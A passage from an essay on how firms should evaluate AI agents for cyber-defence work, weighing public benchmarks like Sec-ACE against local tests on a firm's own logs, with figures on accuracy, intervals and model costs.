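The argument fails at the step from set questions to open-ended investigation. A thousand more questions like Sec-ACE's would make the 76.6% more precise but would not show that the agent can handle an open-ended investigation. The firm could test this by staging an intrusion on its own network and giving the agent no hints. Without such evidence, the manager would be taking the risk that Jajodia and colleagues warn about, that rushed adoption may make security worse.

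The firm would need much less evidence if it only wanted the model to answer its analysts' specific questions about cases they are already working on. Sec-ACE tests something close to that, so the firm could skip showing that the model can do open-ended investigation and test it directly on the firm's own logs. It could use 50 questions from closed cases, with the answers its analysts established at the time. If the model gets 42 right, the Wilson interval runs from 71% to 92%, which is rough but enough to decide whether to start a supervised trial.

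### Local tests and public ones

The advantage of narrow local tests is that they skip some of these steps. A firm that tests a model on its own logs, with its own tools, doesn't have to guess whether the result will carry over to them. Elastic Security Labs' *Evaluating LLMs for SOC automation* also criticizes general leaderboards for scoring only the final text. That criticism fits question-and-answer tests better than Sec-ACE, where agents have to use tools. Elastic's own test is local to its product, and a customer's network may look nothing like the one in the test.

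A local test can also cover choices that a leaderboard leaves fixed. Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* compared 66 models and reasoning settings and found no clear winner. More reasoning often cost more without improving the result, and sometimes lowered the score. *Choose your fighter* recommends that organisations repeat the method themselves. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre goes further and concludes from its scans that the model matters less than how people use it. This is an informed opinion, since its hackathons were not a controlled comparison, but it is a reason to be cautious about any ranking of 28 models in one simple harness.

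Running models in a local test can be cheap. AISI spent less than £1,000 on model usage in two weeks, and one model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150. The expensive part is the time of engineers who know the system well enough to judge the models' answers.

Broad public tests have advantages that a single firm can't match. Outsiders can find mistakes in them, as a group at Microsoft did with CyberSOCEval. They also cover work the firm would not have thought to test. After its phishing attack, the invented firm would probably write a test full of phishing, and might never discover that its chosen model is weak at hunting in Windows logs. It could also hardly afford to try 28 models. On Sec-ACE's hacking contests, the average cost per challenge ranged from 6 cents to $3.84, and the cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, solved 63.4% of the challenges, more than any of the three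 most expensive models. A firm that tested only the model it already paid for would not find out that a cheaper one might do as well.

Ashish Goel of Stanford, one of the outside researchers whose endorsements appear in Cisco's announcement, argues that benchmarks need maintainers who are independent of the companies that make the models. This is a good argument for public tests, since a firm's own test may come from the people who chose the product and want it to succeed. However, Cisco sells security products, so being independent of model makers does not make it completely independent.

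A firm buying a model should base its final choice on a local test. The invented firm could use the investigation and repair tracks of Sec-ACE to pick two or three candidates, then run them on the same 50 questions and a staged intrusion. If the model with the lower public score does clearly better on the firm's own cases, the firm should choose it. But the firm should not publish the result as evidence that this model is better at cyber defence in general, because another firm with different logs could find the opposite.
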